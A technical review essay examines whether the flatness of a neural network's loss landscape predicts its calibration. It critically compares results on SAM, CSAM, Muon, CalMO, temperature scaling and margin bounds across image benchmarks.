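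The soft rank is much easier to estimate from training data. Shoham and colleagues compared it with the trace and the largest eigenvalue on small networks for three image datasets, with 5,000 to 20,000 training examples and a range of training settings. They tested how closely the order of the networks on each measure matched their order by generalization gap. On Kendall's correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the soft rank scored 0.84, the trace 0.28 and the largest eigenvalue 0.08. The soft rank's correlation was stronger among better-calibrated networks and weaker among those that overfitted more.

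For someone deciding whether to trust a model's confidence, this result is circular. Flatness alone predicts the gap only if the confidence is already accurate. If the confidence might be wrong, the prediction also needs a factor that measures miscalibration, and finding that factor takes the same labelled held-out data that would give the test ECE directly. The soft rank can also mislead when a model is overconfident. When a network's logits grow very large, $p(1-p)$ drives the eigenvalues of $G$ toward zero, so the soft rank falls and the predicted gap shrinks while confident mistakes make the real gap worse.

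### Which sign theory predicts

The algebra gives no single sign for the link between sharpness and calibration. It depends on the data behind the ECE and on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. Imagine a two-class network whose logit difference has the same size on every input. It classifies all its training examples correctly and 90% of its test examples. Scaling up its last layer changes no answers, but has these effects:

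| Logit size | Confidence | Curvature at the output | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.187 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 4.4 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.088 |

After interpolation, training accuracy is 1, so training ECE equals 1 minus the average confidence and falls as the curvature falls. On test data, flattening improves calibration between the first two rows of the table, where the network is underconfident, but worsens it between the last two, where the network is overconfident. Networks trained to near-zero loss without strong regularization are typically overconfident, so this mechanism predicts that flatter ones will have higher test ECE.

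The prediction assumes that networks differ mainly in the scale of their logits. If they also differ in their Jacobians, theory does not tell us in general whether flatter networks will be more or less confident. A training method could reduce the weights' influence on the outputs without raising confidence, or even while lowering it. For example, Tan and colleagues argue that SAM improves calibration by keeping the entropy of the predictions higher, which means less extreme probabilities. The output factor alone would then make the network sharper, so if the network measures flatter, the Jacobian must account for the difference.

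Temperature scaling can separate these effects. Fitting one temperature for each network on held-out data removes most of their differences in overall logit scale. If a flatter network's advantage in test ECE disappears after this step, its logits were probably just better scaled, and an engineer could have gotten the same benefit from any of the networks without measuring curvature.

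## Measuring sharpness and calibration together during training

If growing confidence flattens the loss, calibration and curvature should move together while a network trains. In April 2026, Morosini and colleagues published a direct test of this, in which they measured both quantities throughout training. Most earlier studies had compared only finished networks. The two quantities moved together on training data under every optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) in their main comparison, but on test data the result depended on the optimizer.

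### Two curves from one training run

Morosini and colleagues used a small network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, because measuring curvature repeatedly takes a lot of compute. They trained it with cross-entropy on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 5,000 for validation. They compared five optimizers, including SAM, at four learning rates each. Of the other four, gradient descent computes every step from all the training examples, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch. AdamW gives each weight its own step size, and Muon, a newer method, treats each weight matrix as a whole. They measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix.

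Training ECE and sharpness both start low, rise, peak at about the same time and then fall. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the rise in sharpness, which was already known, as "progressive sharpening", which continues until the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian reaches a limit set by the learning rate. That limit is $2/\eta$ for a learning rate $\eta$, because near a minimum a gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$ in a direction of curvature $\lambda$. With $\eta=0.01$, the limit is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so the weights overshoot the minimum but end up closer to it. A curvature of 210 gives −1.1, so each overshoot is larger than the last.

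Researchers call training near this limit the edge of stability. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) explains that the weights then oscillate along the steepest direction while the loss keeps falling on average. Halving the learning rate $\eta$ doubles the sharpness at which gradient descent settles, whatever the network's confidence, so a sharpness reading means little unless the reader knows how the network was trained.

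The table gives the correlation between ECE and sharpness over the course of a run, averaged over the four learning rates.

| Optimizer | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SGD | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

A calibration measure that uses no bins gave nearly the same numbers, so binning did not create the pattern. Muon's results varied a lot across learning rates (standard deviation of 0.26 on training data and 0.28 on test data).

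These correlations are less informative than they look. Two curves that each rise once and fall once will correlate strongly, whatever causes the changes. The coefficient also does not reflect the size of the changes, so it would be the same whether training ECE peaked at 0.02 or 0.2. Because each coefficient is calculated from many points in a single training run, it cannot show that the flatter of two finished networks is better calibrated. Morosini and colleagues nevertheless infer that models that stay in less sharp regions stay better calibrated.

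The test column is the one that matters for oversight, and the relation disappears there under AdamW and Muon. Both optimizers are used to train language models. AdamW has long been a standard choice, and *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several large models trained with Muon.

### Why the training curves fall together

Morosini and colleagues explain the link through the margins. Let $m_i$ be the margin of training example $i$, and define the margin moment

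$$Q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-m_i}.$$

A large margin adds almost nothing to $Q$, so the examples closest to being wrong dominate it. Their second theorem covers the period after interpolation, when every margin is positive. With $K$ classes,

$$\frac{Q}{K}\ \le\ \text{training ECE}\ \le\ (K-1)\,Q .$$

If, in addition, no example's Jacobian has a norm above $C$, the sharpness obeys

$$\lambda_{\max}(G)\ \le\ 2C^2(K-1)\,Q\ \le\ 2C^2K(K-1)\cdot\text{training ECE}.$$

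The proof starts after interpolation, when every bin has accuracy 1, so the training ECE is the average of $1-p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class. Softmax gives $1-p_c=S/(1+S)$, where $S$ is the sum of $e^{z_k-z_c}$ over the $K-1$ wrong classes. The largest term in $S$ is $e^{-m}$, so $S$ lies between $e^{-m}$ and $(K-1)e^{-m}$. The sharpness bound also depends on $1-p_c$, because the largest eigenvalue of $\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ is at most $2(1-p_c)$.

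If there are 10 classes and every margin is 5, then $Q=e^{-5}=0.0067$, and the training ECE must lie between 0.0007 and 0.061. The exact softmax formula narrows this range to between 0.0067 and 0.057, depending on whether one wrong class or all nine come within 5 of the correct one. The sharpness is at most $0.12\,C^2$. Both upper bounds shrink exponentially as the margins grow.

High sharpness guarantees some training ECE, but low sharpness doesn't guarantee low ECE, because a network with a small Jacobian can be flat while its training ECE is large. The guaranteed minimum is also often very small. With 10 classes, a sharpness of 200 and $C=10$, it is 0.011. The theorem applies only from interpolation onward, whereas Morosini and colleagues consider the correlation before that point the surprising part of their result. For the earlier period they prove only upper limits on ECE and sharpness,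 and two quantities with a common upper limit need not move together. They don't claim that their bounds are tight, or that the condition on the Jacobian holds for deep networks in general.

At this stage, then, training ECE measures only underconfidence, and it can fall to zero while the network becomes overconfident on new images.

An appendix repeats the experiment with squared error in place of cross-entropy, and there the underconfidence never goes away. Squared error pulls the correct class's logit toward 1 and the others toward 0. Once the network has fitted these targets, softmax turns them into a confidence of

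$$\frac{e}{e+9}\approx0.23$$

for 10 classes. A network that classifies every training image correctly therefore has a training ECE of about 0.77. Sharpness stays high as well, because the second derivative of squared error with respect to the logits is a constant, $2/K$, and doesn't shrink as the fit improves.

Morosini and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to squared error not being a proper scoring rule (a loss for which reporting the true probabilities is the best strategy), but squared error on probabilities is the Brier score, which is proper. The underconfidence more likely comes from passing the outputs through a softmax that wasn't used in training. A temperature of 0.1 would turn the logits 1 and 0 into 10 and 0 and raise the confidence to 0.9996. In this experiment, ECE and sharpness rise and level off together for separate reasons, so the similar shape of their curves is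 weak evidence of a link between them.

### From training data to new data

The split between training and test calibration has a history. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, divided test ECE into the ECE on the training data and the difference between the two. They trained image networks of several designs on pictures from CIFAR-5m, a collection of synthetic images that imitates CIFAR-10, and drew two conclusions. Training ECE was close to zero throughout training, even while the networks still made many training errors. And the calibration gap stayed within the error gap:

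$$|\text{test ECE}-\text{training ECE}|\le|\text{test error}-\text{training error}|.$$

Carrell and colleagues found both regularities empirically across their settings, but they say that neither holds universally. The first suggests that training ECE may often be small even where later work reports it rising and falling.

One run by Carrell and colleagues shows how overconfidence develops. They trained a small transformer on 10,000 images to tell cars from trucks. After 608 batches it still made many test errors but was well calibrated. By batch 992 its test error had dropped further, but it gave most answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, and its test ECE was rising. By batch 4,032 its training error and training ECE were both near zero, while its test ECE had climbed close to its test error rate. When they gave a network fresh images at every step, so that it could not memorize a fixed set,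 its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

The first theorem of Morosini and colleagues applies to test data too. It uses a robust margin $m_\varepsilon$, the smallest margin the network has on any input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the matching moment $Q_\varepsilon$, the average of $e^{-m_\varepsilon}$:

$$\text{ECE}\le(K-1)\,Q_\varepsilon,\qquad \lambda_{\max}(G)\le 2C^2(K-1)\,Q_\varepsilon .$$

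An error has a negative margin, so it adds more than 1 to the sum behind $Q_\varepsilon$. The average therefore exceeds the error rate, and with 10 classes the ECE bound exceeds 9 times the error rate. Above about 11% error, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore useless, since ECE never exceeds 1. With 100 classes, this happens above about 1% error. Confident mistakes can make the bound useless at much lower error rates. A mistake with a margin of −5 adds $e^5\approx148$ to the sum, so one per 1,000 images pushes the 10-class bound above 1, although mistakes at that rate can raise the ECE itself by at most 0.001.

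Computing the margin in these bounds also requires knowing the right answer. When a network is in use, an engineer can compute only the predicted margin, the gap between the two highest logits, which is positive whether the answer is right or wrong. Morosini and colleagues use this difference to explain that test ECE can rise late in training because predicted margins keep growing on the test images the network gets wrong.

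### Flat minima or suppressed steep directions

A correlation cannot show whether changing curvature would change calibration, so Morosini and colleagues also compared optimizers that affect curvature in different ways. SAM steers training toward flat regions. Muon and BulkSGD limit how far the weights move in steep directions, whether or not training ends in a flat region.

Muon takes the averaged gradient $M$ of a weight matrix and computes its singular value decomposition $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits the gradient into separate directions with strengths on the diagonal of $\Sigma$. It then drops the strengths and updates the weights with $UV^\top$. If three directions have strengths of 100, 1 and 0.01, Muon moves equally far along each. BulkSGD goes further and removes the gradient's component along the one, three or five Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

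On the small network, SAM kept sharpness lower than gradient descent and SGD did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar level and fell more slowly. Muon and BulkSGD had much lower ECE peaks and faster declines. BulkSGD did so even though its sharpness climbed into the thousands and its loss oscillated severely, which makes it hardly usable as an optimizer. Morosini and colleagues conclude that calibration on the training data depends more on how training handles steep directions than on how flat the landscape is where training ends. In their abstract, published with the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they call these comparisons "causal tests" that confirm the mechanism.

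That is too strong, because the optimizers differ in more than their treatment of steep directions. Ruan and colleagues cite several studies in which Muon trained nearly twice as fast as Adam or SGD. After interpolation, an optimizer that fits the training data faster will show a lower training ECE at any given step because its confidence reaches 1 sooner, though this wouldn't by itself explain the lower peaks. Step size is another possible confound. When Itin compared modified versions of Muon and Adam with the originals on an 18-layer image network, matching the effective learning rates removed about half of the gain for Muon and most of the difference for Adam. Muon is also only an indirect test, because it evens out the strengths of the gradient's directions, and the strongest directions need not be the most curved. Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) report in *Muon is Not That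 Special* that updates with random or even inverted strengths work just as well, though they were not studying calibration.

The comparison also gives a different result on test data. Morosini and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images three times with each of four optimizers, using ordinary cross-entropy. The last column shows test ECE divided by the test error rate.

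| Optimizer | Training ECE | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Test ECE ÷ test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000 | 75.2% | 0.081 | 0.33 |
| AdamW | 0.000 | 80.7% | 0.061 | 0.32 |
| Muon | 0.003 | 80.3% | 0.065 | 0.33 |
| SAM | 0.006 | 85.0% | 0.020 | 0.13 |

SAM, the flat-minima method, has the highest training ECE but by far the lowest test ECE, which is the measure that matters for deferral. Both results apparently occur because SAM leaves training confidence slightly further from 1. Tan and colleagues found the same advantage for SAM with larger image networks.

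Muon also looks less unusual in the last column. Morosini and colleagues describe its test overconfidence as severe, based on the small network. In ResNet-20, its test ECE is about a third of its error rate, just as for SGD and AdamW, and the difference of 0.004 between Muon and AdamW is well within the spread across repeated runs. Only SAM has a lower ratio. Its higher accuracy contributes to its low ECE, but if its ECE were also a third of its error rate, it would be about 0.05.

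### Training for robust margins

Morosini and colleagues suspect that large training margins are often fragile. A network may separate the correct class widely on a training image and lose that separation when the image changes slightly, so a similar test image would not inherit the margin. They designed a training objective, CalMO, to make margins sturdier. It adds two penalties to the cross-entropy loss:

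$$\ell_{\text{CE}}+0.5\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr)+0.01\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|^2 .$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a copy of the image altered to raise the loss, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the network's probabilities differ between the original and the copy. The last term penalizes margins that change quickly as the pixels change. The search for $x_{\text{adv}}$ starts at the original image and takes three steps of 2/255 of the pixel range, so it can move at most 6/255, although the nominal radius is 8/255.

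Both penalties concern changes to the image, not to the weights, although Morosini and colleagues call the last term a flatness term. An improvement from CalMO is therefore evidence about sensitivity to inputs, and only weak evidence about the flatness of the loss landscape.

The next table gives test ECE, with test accuracy in brackets, for CalMO and two older methods that also restrain confidence during training. Label smoothing trains the network toward targets slightly below 1 for the correct class. Focal loss gives less weight to examples on which the network is already confident and right.

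| Optimizer | Cross-entropy | CalMO | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.081 (75.2%) | 0.056 (80.1%) | 0.029 (78.0%) | 0.082 (81.0%) |
| AdamW | 0.061 (80.7%) | 0.045 (83.2%) | 0.042 (80.5%) | 0.059 (85.8%) |
| Muon | 0.065 (80.3%) | 0.019 (81.7%) | 0.025 (78.7%) | 0.045 (82.4%) |
| SAM | 0.020 (85.0%) | 0.017 (85.2%) | 0.089 (84.0%) | 0.067 (86.2%) |

CalMO lowers test ECE under all four optimizers, and most of all under Muon. Some of the improvement reflects better accuracy. If SGD's ECE had stayed at a third of its error rate, the accuracy gain of 4.9 percentage points alone would have lowered it to about 0.065, and CalMO reached 0.056. The same calculation predicts 0.053 for AdamW, against a measured 0.045. For Muon it predicts 0.060, far above the measured 0.019, so something beyond accuracy must have changed. Neither penalty achieved this result by itself,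 as Muon's ECE was 0.046 with only the pixel-sensitivity term and 0.052 with only the adversarial term.

With SGD and AdamW, focal loss gave lower average ECE than CalMO, though its results varied more between runs. With SAM, both older methods made calibration much worse, perhaps because SAM already lowers confidence and lowering it further makes the model underconfident. SAM with no extra penalty reached nearly the same ECE as Muon with CalMO and was 3.3 points more accurate.

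Every run had 10,000 steps of 128 images, or about 28 passes through the training set. The runs still differed in computation, since SAM needs two gradients per step and CalMO has to search for an altered image. Morosini and colleagues argue that longer training with cross-entropy would not close the gap, because those runs reached their best validation results well before step 10,000 and then got worse. They did not tune the two penalty weights, which counts in CalMO's favor. But they did not compare CalMO with temperature scaling, which corrects the overall size of the logits with less computation. They also did not measure ranking quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether CalMO would help a reviewer find more of the errors.

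### Muon and other optimizers beyond these experiments

No independent replication of the correlations or the CalMO results appears to have been published by early December 2026. Related work on optimizers is relevant to parts of the account, but most of it does not measure calibration.

Ruan and colleagues offer evidence against the idea that Muon's margins are especially fragile. They trained two image networks on ImageNet and tested them on copies of its validation images degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. Muon had the highest average accuracy with both networks, although SGD did slightly better on blur and digital distortion with one of them. With the other, a transformer, Muon's average margin at the last layer was 3.29, compared with 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. These corruptions are milder than the adversarial changes that CalMO guards against. A higher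 average margin can also coexist with very negative margins on the remaining errors, so Muon could be more robust on average and still overconfident when wrong. But these results are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of Muon's margins away from the training data.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares Muon and AdamW from matched starting weights on two language models and on two image transformers trained on CIFAR-100. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so severe overconfidence should have raised Muon's loss unless better accuracy offset it. Muon's poor test calibration may therefore be specific to small networks trained for many epochs on a few thousand images.

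*Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) shows more cleanly that the update rule affects confidence, because accuracy did not change. The method, which does not require measuring sharpness, removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights. (Muon's "orthogonalization" is a different operation.) In ReLU networks without bias terms, lengthening the weight vector mainly enlarges the logits, so removing this part takes away an easy way to lower the loss by becoming more confident. Hedges proves that a simplified version settles at points where the only way to lower the loss further is to raise confidence, not to improve the boundary between classes. On CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels, the method matched SGD's accuracy with lower test loss and less overconfidence, and the advantage persisted on corrupted images.

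Controlling confidence during training may not be worth the effort if an engineer can correct it afterward. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) makes this case by splitting test loss into calibration error, which a correction after training can remove, and refinement error, which reflects how well the model's scores distinguish the cases. It shows that the two reach their minimums at different times. Once a network separates its training examples well, it can become overconfident on new data while its refinement error is still falling, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between the two. The paper recommends training until refinement error is lowest and then calibrating on held-out data. By that standard, neither the peak nor the later decline of training ECE is a good guide for choosing which saved version of a network to keep.

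## Comparing networks trained in different ways

Morosini and colleagues followed calibration and sharpness through single training runs. Engineers more often have to choose among finished networks, and researchers disagree about whether the better-calibrated ones are flatter. Tan and colleagues report that SAM produces flatter networks with better calibration. Mason-Williams, Ekholm and Huszar (2024), in *Explicit Regularisation, Sharpness and Calibration*, found that calibrated networks typically lie at sharper minima than the baselines. A larger study by Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, reached much the same conclusion. Test ECE also fell in that study when networks were trained with SAM, so its disagreement with Tan and colleagues is about how sharpness changed.

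### How SAM could reward uncertainty

Tan and colleagues begin with a single training example. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class at its current weights, $\tilde p$ the same probability at the higher point that SAM steps to, and $g$ the gradient of the example's loss. Taylor's theorem gives the loss after an uphill step of length $\rho$:

$$-\log\tilde p=-\log p+\rho\|g\|+\tfrac12\rho^2\kappa,$$

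where $\kappa$ is the curvature along the step at some point on the way. The step raises the loss unless the surface bends downward enough to cancel the slope. The proof assumes that it doesn't: the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian must stay above $-\|g\|/\rho$ along the whole step. The curvature term can then cancel at most half of the increase, which gives

$$\tilde p\ \le\ e^{-\rho\|g\|/2}\,p .$$

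If $\rho=0.05$ and the gradient has length 4, the assumption rules out curvature below −80, and a correct-class probability of 0.95 falls to 0.86 or less.

The second part of the argument brings in entropy:

$$-\log\tilde p\ \ \ge\ -\log p-\lambda H(p)+H(\tilde p),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}.$$

Here $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and largest at one half. Because $\tilde p$ is smaller than $p$, the factor $\lambda$ is greater than 1 (2.8 in the example). SAM minimizes the left side, and Tan and colleagues conclude that this works like ordinary training with a bonus for entropy at the current weights, which keeps $p$ further from 1. They also found that $\lambda$ is larger late in training, when an ordinary network tends to become overconfident.

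The inequality is too loose to prove this. In the example, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is −0.10. A cross-entropy loss is never negative, so the inequality would hold there whatever SAM did. A simpler argument supports the same conclusion. Once an ordinary network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss. SAM computes the loss at shifted weights, where the network may get some of those examples wrong, and larger logits increase the loss from those mistakes.

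Measurements give better support than either argument. As Tan and colleagues raised $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.2, the entropy kept rising in two residual networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also checked the curvature assumption while training a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer (a design that treats an image as a sequence of patches) on ImageNet. The assumption held at the fixed radius they used on CIFAR-10, but the smallest eigenvalue fell steadily along the step, so a longer step is more likely to break it.

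In practice, SAM follows the average gradient of a batch of examples. The result then applies to the geometric mean of the batch's correct-class probabilities, so the probability for an individual example can still rise.

### Calibrated SAM

Tan and colleagues also designed a variant, CSAM, that pushes harder against confidence. The uphill step stays the same. For the downhill step, CSAM reduces the weight of examples that the shifted network already gets right with a probability above one half:

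$$\tilde\ell=\begin{cases}-\log\tilde p & \text{if }\tilde p\le\tfrac12,\\[2pt]-(1+\tilde p)^{-\gamma}\log\tilde p & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary SAM. With $\gamma=1$, an example at $\tilde p=0.9$ keeps 53% of its weight, and no example loses more than half. Focal loss uses the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ instead, which would leave the same example with 10%. CSAM therefore combines SAM with a milder form of the older reweighting used in focal loss.

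In a test of ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, the effect of $\gamma$ depended on $\rho$. At $\rho=0.05$, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 lowered test ECE from 1.77% to 0.65%. At $\rho=0.1$, ordinary SAM already had an ECE of 0.82%. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 lowered it to 0.54%, but a $\gamma$ of 2 raised it to 2.04%. Accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 94.9%, so the changes in ECE came almost entirely from confidence. The best setting is not very stable, however. In a separate sweep of the same network at $\rho=0.05$, Tan and colleagues found that ECE was lowest at $\gamma=1$ and markedly worse by $\gamma=2$.

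### ImageNet before and after temperature scaling

The main test used ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Tan and colleagues set aside a fifth of the validation images to choose when to stop training and to fit a temperature, and tested on the rest. The ordinary runs used SGD for the residual network (ResNet-50) and AdamW for the two vision transformers (ViT).

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Test ECE after temperature scaling |
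|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 76.97% | 3.39% | 1.80% |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.32% | 1.52% | 1.54% |
| ResNet-50 | CSAM | 77.95% | 1.18% | 1.09% |
| ViT-S/32 | AdamW | 65.03% | 9.11% | 2.63% |
| ViT-S/32 | SAM | 69.21% | 3.04% | 1.18% |
| ViT-S/32 | CSAM | 70.01% | 2.88% | 0.92% |
| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 71.35% | 9.72% | 3.66% |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.42% | 1.76% | 1.66% |
| ViT-S/16 | CSAM | 75.91% | 1.58% | 1.34% |

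Without temperature scaling, SAM cuts ECE by more than half for ResNet-50 and by more than four fifths for ViT-S/16. Temperature scaling removes 75% to 86% of SAM's advantage, depending on the network. For ResNet-50, the remaining gap is 0.26 percentage points, and the results don't include any measure of spread across repeated runs. The 2-point gap that remains for ViT-S/16 is more convincing. For ViT-S/32, an ordinary network with temperature scaling (2.63% ECE) is better calibrated than a SAM network without it (3.04%).

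Results on CIFAR-100 show even more clearly how much of the difference is one of scale. Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-56 with SGD, SAM, CSAM and two other SAM variants. Test ECE ranged from 1.31% for CSAM to 13.14% for SGD before temperature scaling, and from 1.31% to 1.64% across the five methods afterward. ASAM, a variant that measures its uphill step relative to the size of each weight, had four times the ECE of ordinary SAM before scaling (6.48% against 1.59%) and a slightly lower ECE afterward.

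Differences in logit scale do not explain all of SAM's advantage in calibration. For a wide residual network on the same data, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the ordinary network only from 3.95% to 3.38% and that of the SAM network from 2.11% to 1.89%, so most of SAM's advantage remained. Such a network's confidence has errors that no single temperature can fix, and SAM seems to have reduced some of them.

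### Corrupted images

Tan and colleagues also tested the ImageNet networks on images with added blur or noise, averaging over five levels of severity. SAM had lower test ECE in every case.

| Network | Training | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 7.97% | 4.23% | 17.29% |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 4.91% | 3.74% | 6.92% |
| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 14.14% | 12.27% | 18.63% |
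| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 2.92% | 3.58% | 5.02% |

These figures are for networks without temperature scaling, so they compare SAM with an uncalibrated baseline. A temperature fitted on clean images would also have lowered the baseline's confidence on corrupted ones. ViT-S/16 was overconfident by nearly 10 points on clean images, so the same correction might have removed much of its 12 to 14 points of overconfidence on blurred ones.

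The ResNet-50 result on impulse noise is more likely to remain after temperature scaling. The SGD network's ECE rises from 3.39% on clean images to 17.29% on noisy ones, and a temperature that corrects the error on clean images would probably leave much of the error on noisy ones. This matters in practice because engineers often have labelled data only from before a change in conditions. SAM's accuracy on the noisy images is less than 3 points higher than SGD's (27.9% against 25.0%), too small a gap to explain the 10-point difference in ECE between the two networks.

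### When the radius is too large

A larger $\rho$ doesn't always help. As $\rho$ increased from 0.02 to 0.2, test ECE on CIFAR-10 fell and then rose, while entropy rose throughout. The most likely explanation is that the networks went from overconfident to underconfident, but Tan and colleagues don't report the direction of the error. Once ECE began to rise, it rose more abruptly in the 20-layer network than in the 56-layer one. Tan and colleagues suggest that SAM has a stronger effect on networks with less capacity.

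Mason-Williams and colleagues tried a wider range of $\rho$ with an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10. Test ECE fell from 18.6% without SAM to 10.8% at $\rho=0.05$ and 2.6% at $\rho=0.25$, then rose to 7.9% at $\rho=0.5$. At $\rho=0.5$, SAM was preventing the network from learning the task well. The network classified only about 64% of its training images correctly, and its test accuracy had dropped from 83.5% to 62.9%.

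The best radius therefore depends on the network, the data and the rest of the training setup. A radius that calibrates one network can leave another overconfident or underconfident, and finding the right one requires labelled held-out data. SAM loses part of its advantage over temperature scaling because each new radius requires retraining the network.

### Two measurements of sharpness

For one set of networks, ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, Tan and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian along with test ECE.

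| Training | Test ECE | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 13.0% | 632 |
| SGD with label smoothing | 2.3% | 584 |
| SGD with focal loss | 1.9% | 497 |
| SAM | 1.3% | 178 |
| CSAM | 1.1% | 148 |

They take this as evidence that flatter networks are better calibrated, and the five methods do rank in the same order in both columns. But the sizes of the changes don't match well. Label smoothing removed more than four fifths of the ECE while lowering sharpness by only 8%, which is less than the spread between runs. Going from focal loss to SAM lowered sharpness by nearly two thirds but ECE by only about half a point. Something other than curvature must explain most of the improvement from label smoothing.

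Mason-Williams and colleagues designed their comparison more strictly. They trained each network under six conditions: no regularization, weight decay, data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), and each of these three with SAM. In each of ten repetitions, all six versions started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order. They relied mainly on the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness to avoid Dinh and colleagues' objection that rescaling can change sharpness at will. Their third measure was the average change in loss at 100 nearby settings of the weights.

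The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The training accuracies are calculated as test accuracy plus the reported gap between the two. Higher values in the last two columns mean a sharper network.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test ECE | Test ECE ÷ test error | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 100% | 72.0% | 18.6% | 0.66 | 0.032 | 35 |
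| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 17.4% | 0.62 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 10.8% | 0.52 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 9.6% | 0.48 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 7.7% | 0.68 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 1.4% | 0.15 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The unregularized network is the flattest and the worst calibrated. The network trained with augmentation and SAM has less than a tenth of the unregularized network's ECE and 174 times its Fisher–Rao norm. SAM is designed to find flat minima, but it made the unregularized network sharper on all three measures.

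The pattern is less regular on TinyImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, for which Mason-Williams and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet. They could not compute relative flatness because it needed more memory than they had. SAM alone lowered test ECE from 25.7% to 22.3% and made the network slightly flatter on the two remaining measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and the change in loss at nearby weights. Weight decay alone lowered ECE to 20.2%, with a higher Fisher–Rao norm but a smaller change in loss. Adding SAM to augmentation cut ECE from 10.2% to 4.4%, again with slightly lower sharpness on both measures. The significance tests covered only increases in sharpness relative to the unregularized network, so SAM's decrease appears as a non-significant result.

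### Does saturation explain the disagreement?

Mason-Williams and colleagues explain their results by the complexity of the function a network learns. They think regularization can lead to more tightly constrained decision boundaries, and that a sharper minimum reflects this. To illustrate this, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Every network classified every point correctly, but sharpness rose as the rings moved closer together.

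A simpler possible explanation is that the unregularized ResNet-18 looks flat because its training outputs are saturated. It had reached 100% training accuracy and an average training loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a correct-class probability of about 0.9999. At that probability, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the curvature is about 0.0001, a hundredth of its value at a probability of 0.99. The network's test ECE would be high because it stays very confident when it is wrong. SAM and augmentation would leave the training probabilities further from 1, which would make a network measure as sharper and also less overconfident. This is an inference that neither group tested directly, but several published results are relevant to it.

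The networks also differ in training accuracy, and those that fitted their training data less completely measured as sharper by the Fisher–Rao norm. The four networks in the table that fitted all of their training data have norms below 0.13. At 99.0% training accuracy the norm is 3.9, and at 97.7% it is 5.6. The SAM networks with larger radii continue the trend, with about 93% accuracy and a norm of 8.7 at $\rho=0.25$, and 64% accuracy and a norm of 14.8 at $\rho=0.5$. Relative flatness stops rising at the end of this series and then falls slightly, as the algebra also predicts for a measure that combines large logits with $p(1-p)$.

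A second test comes from an experiment Mason-Williams and colleagues ran to support their own explanation. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained ResNet-18 until it fitted every label. Memorizing random labels requires a far more irregular function than learning real ones. The Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 108 with 20% random labels and to 283 when all were random.

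But they computed sharpness with the original labels, which these networks had not been trained on. Their version of the Fisher–Rao norm uses the gradient of the loss, so each example the network had memorized under a false label counted as a confident mistake with a steep slope. Relative flatness uses only second derivatives, which don't depend on the labels, and it rose only from 34 to 47. These networks all had nearly the same training loss, about 0.0001. In the comparison of training methods, by contrast, relative flatness varied from 35 to 4,971. Relative flatness therefore seems to depend much more on how saturated a network is than on how complicated a function it has learned.

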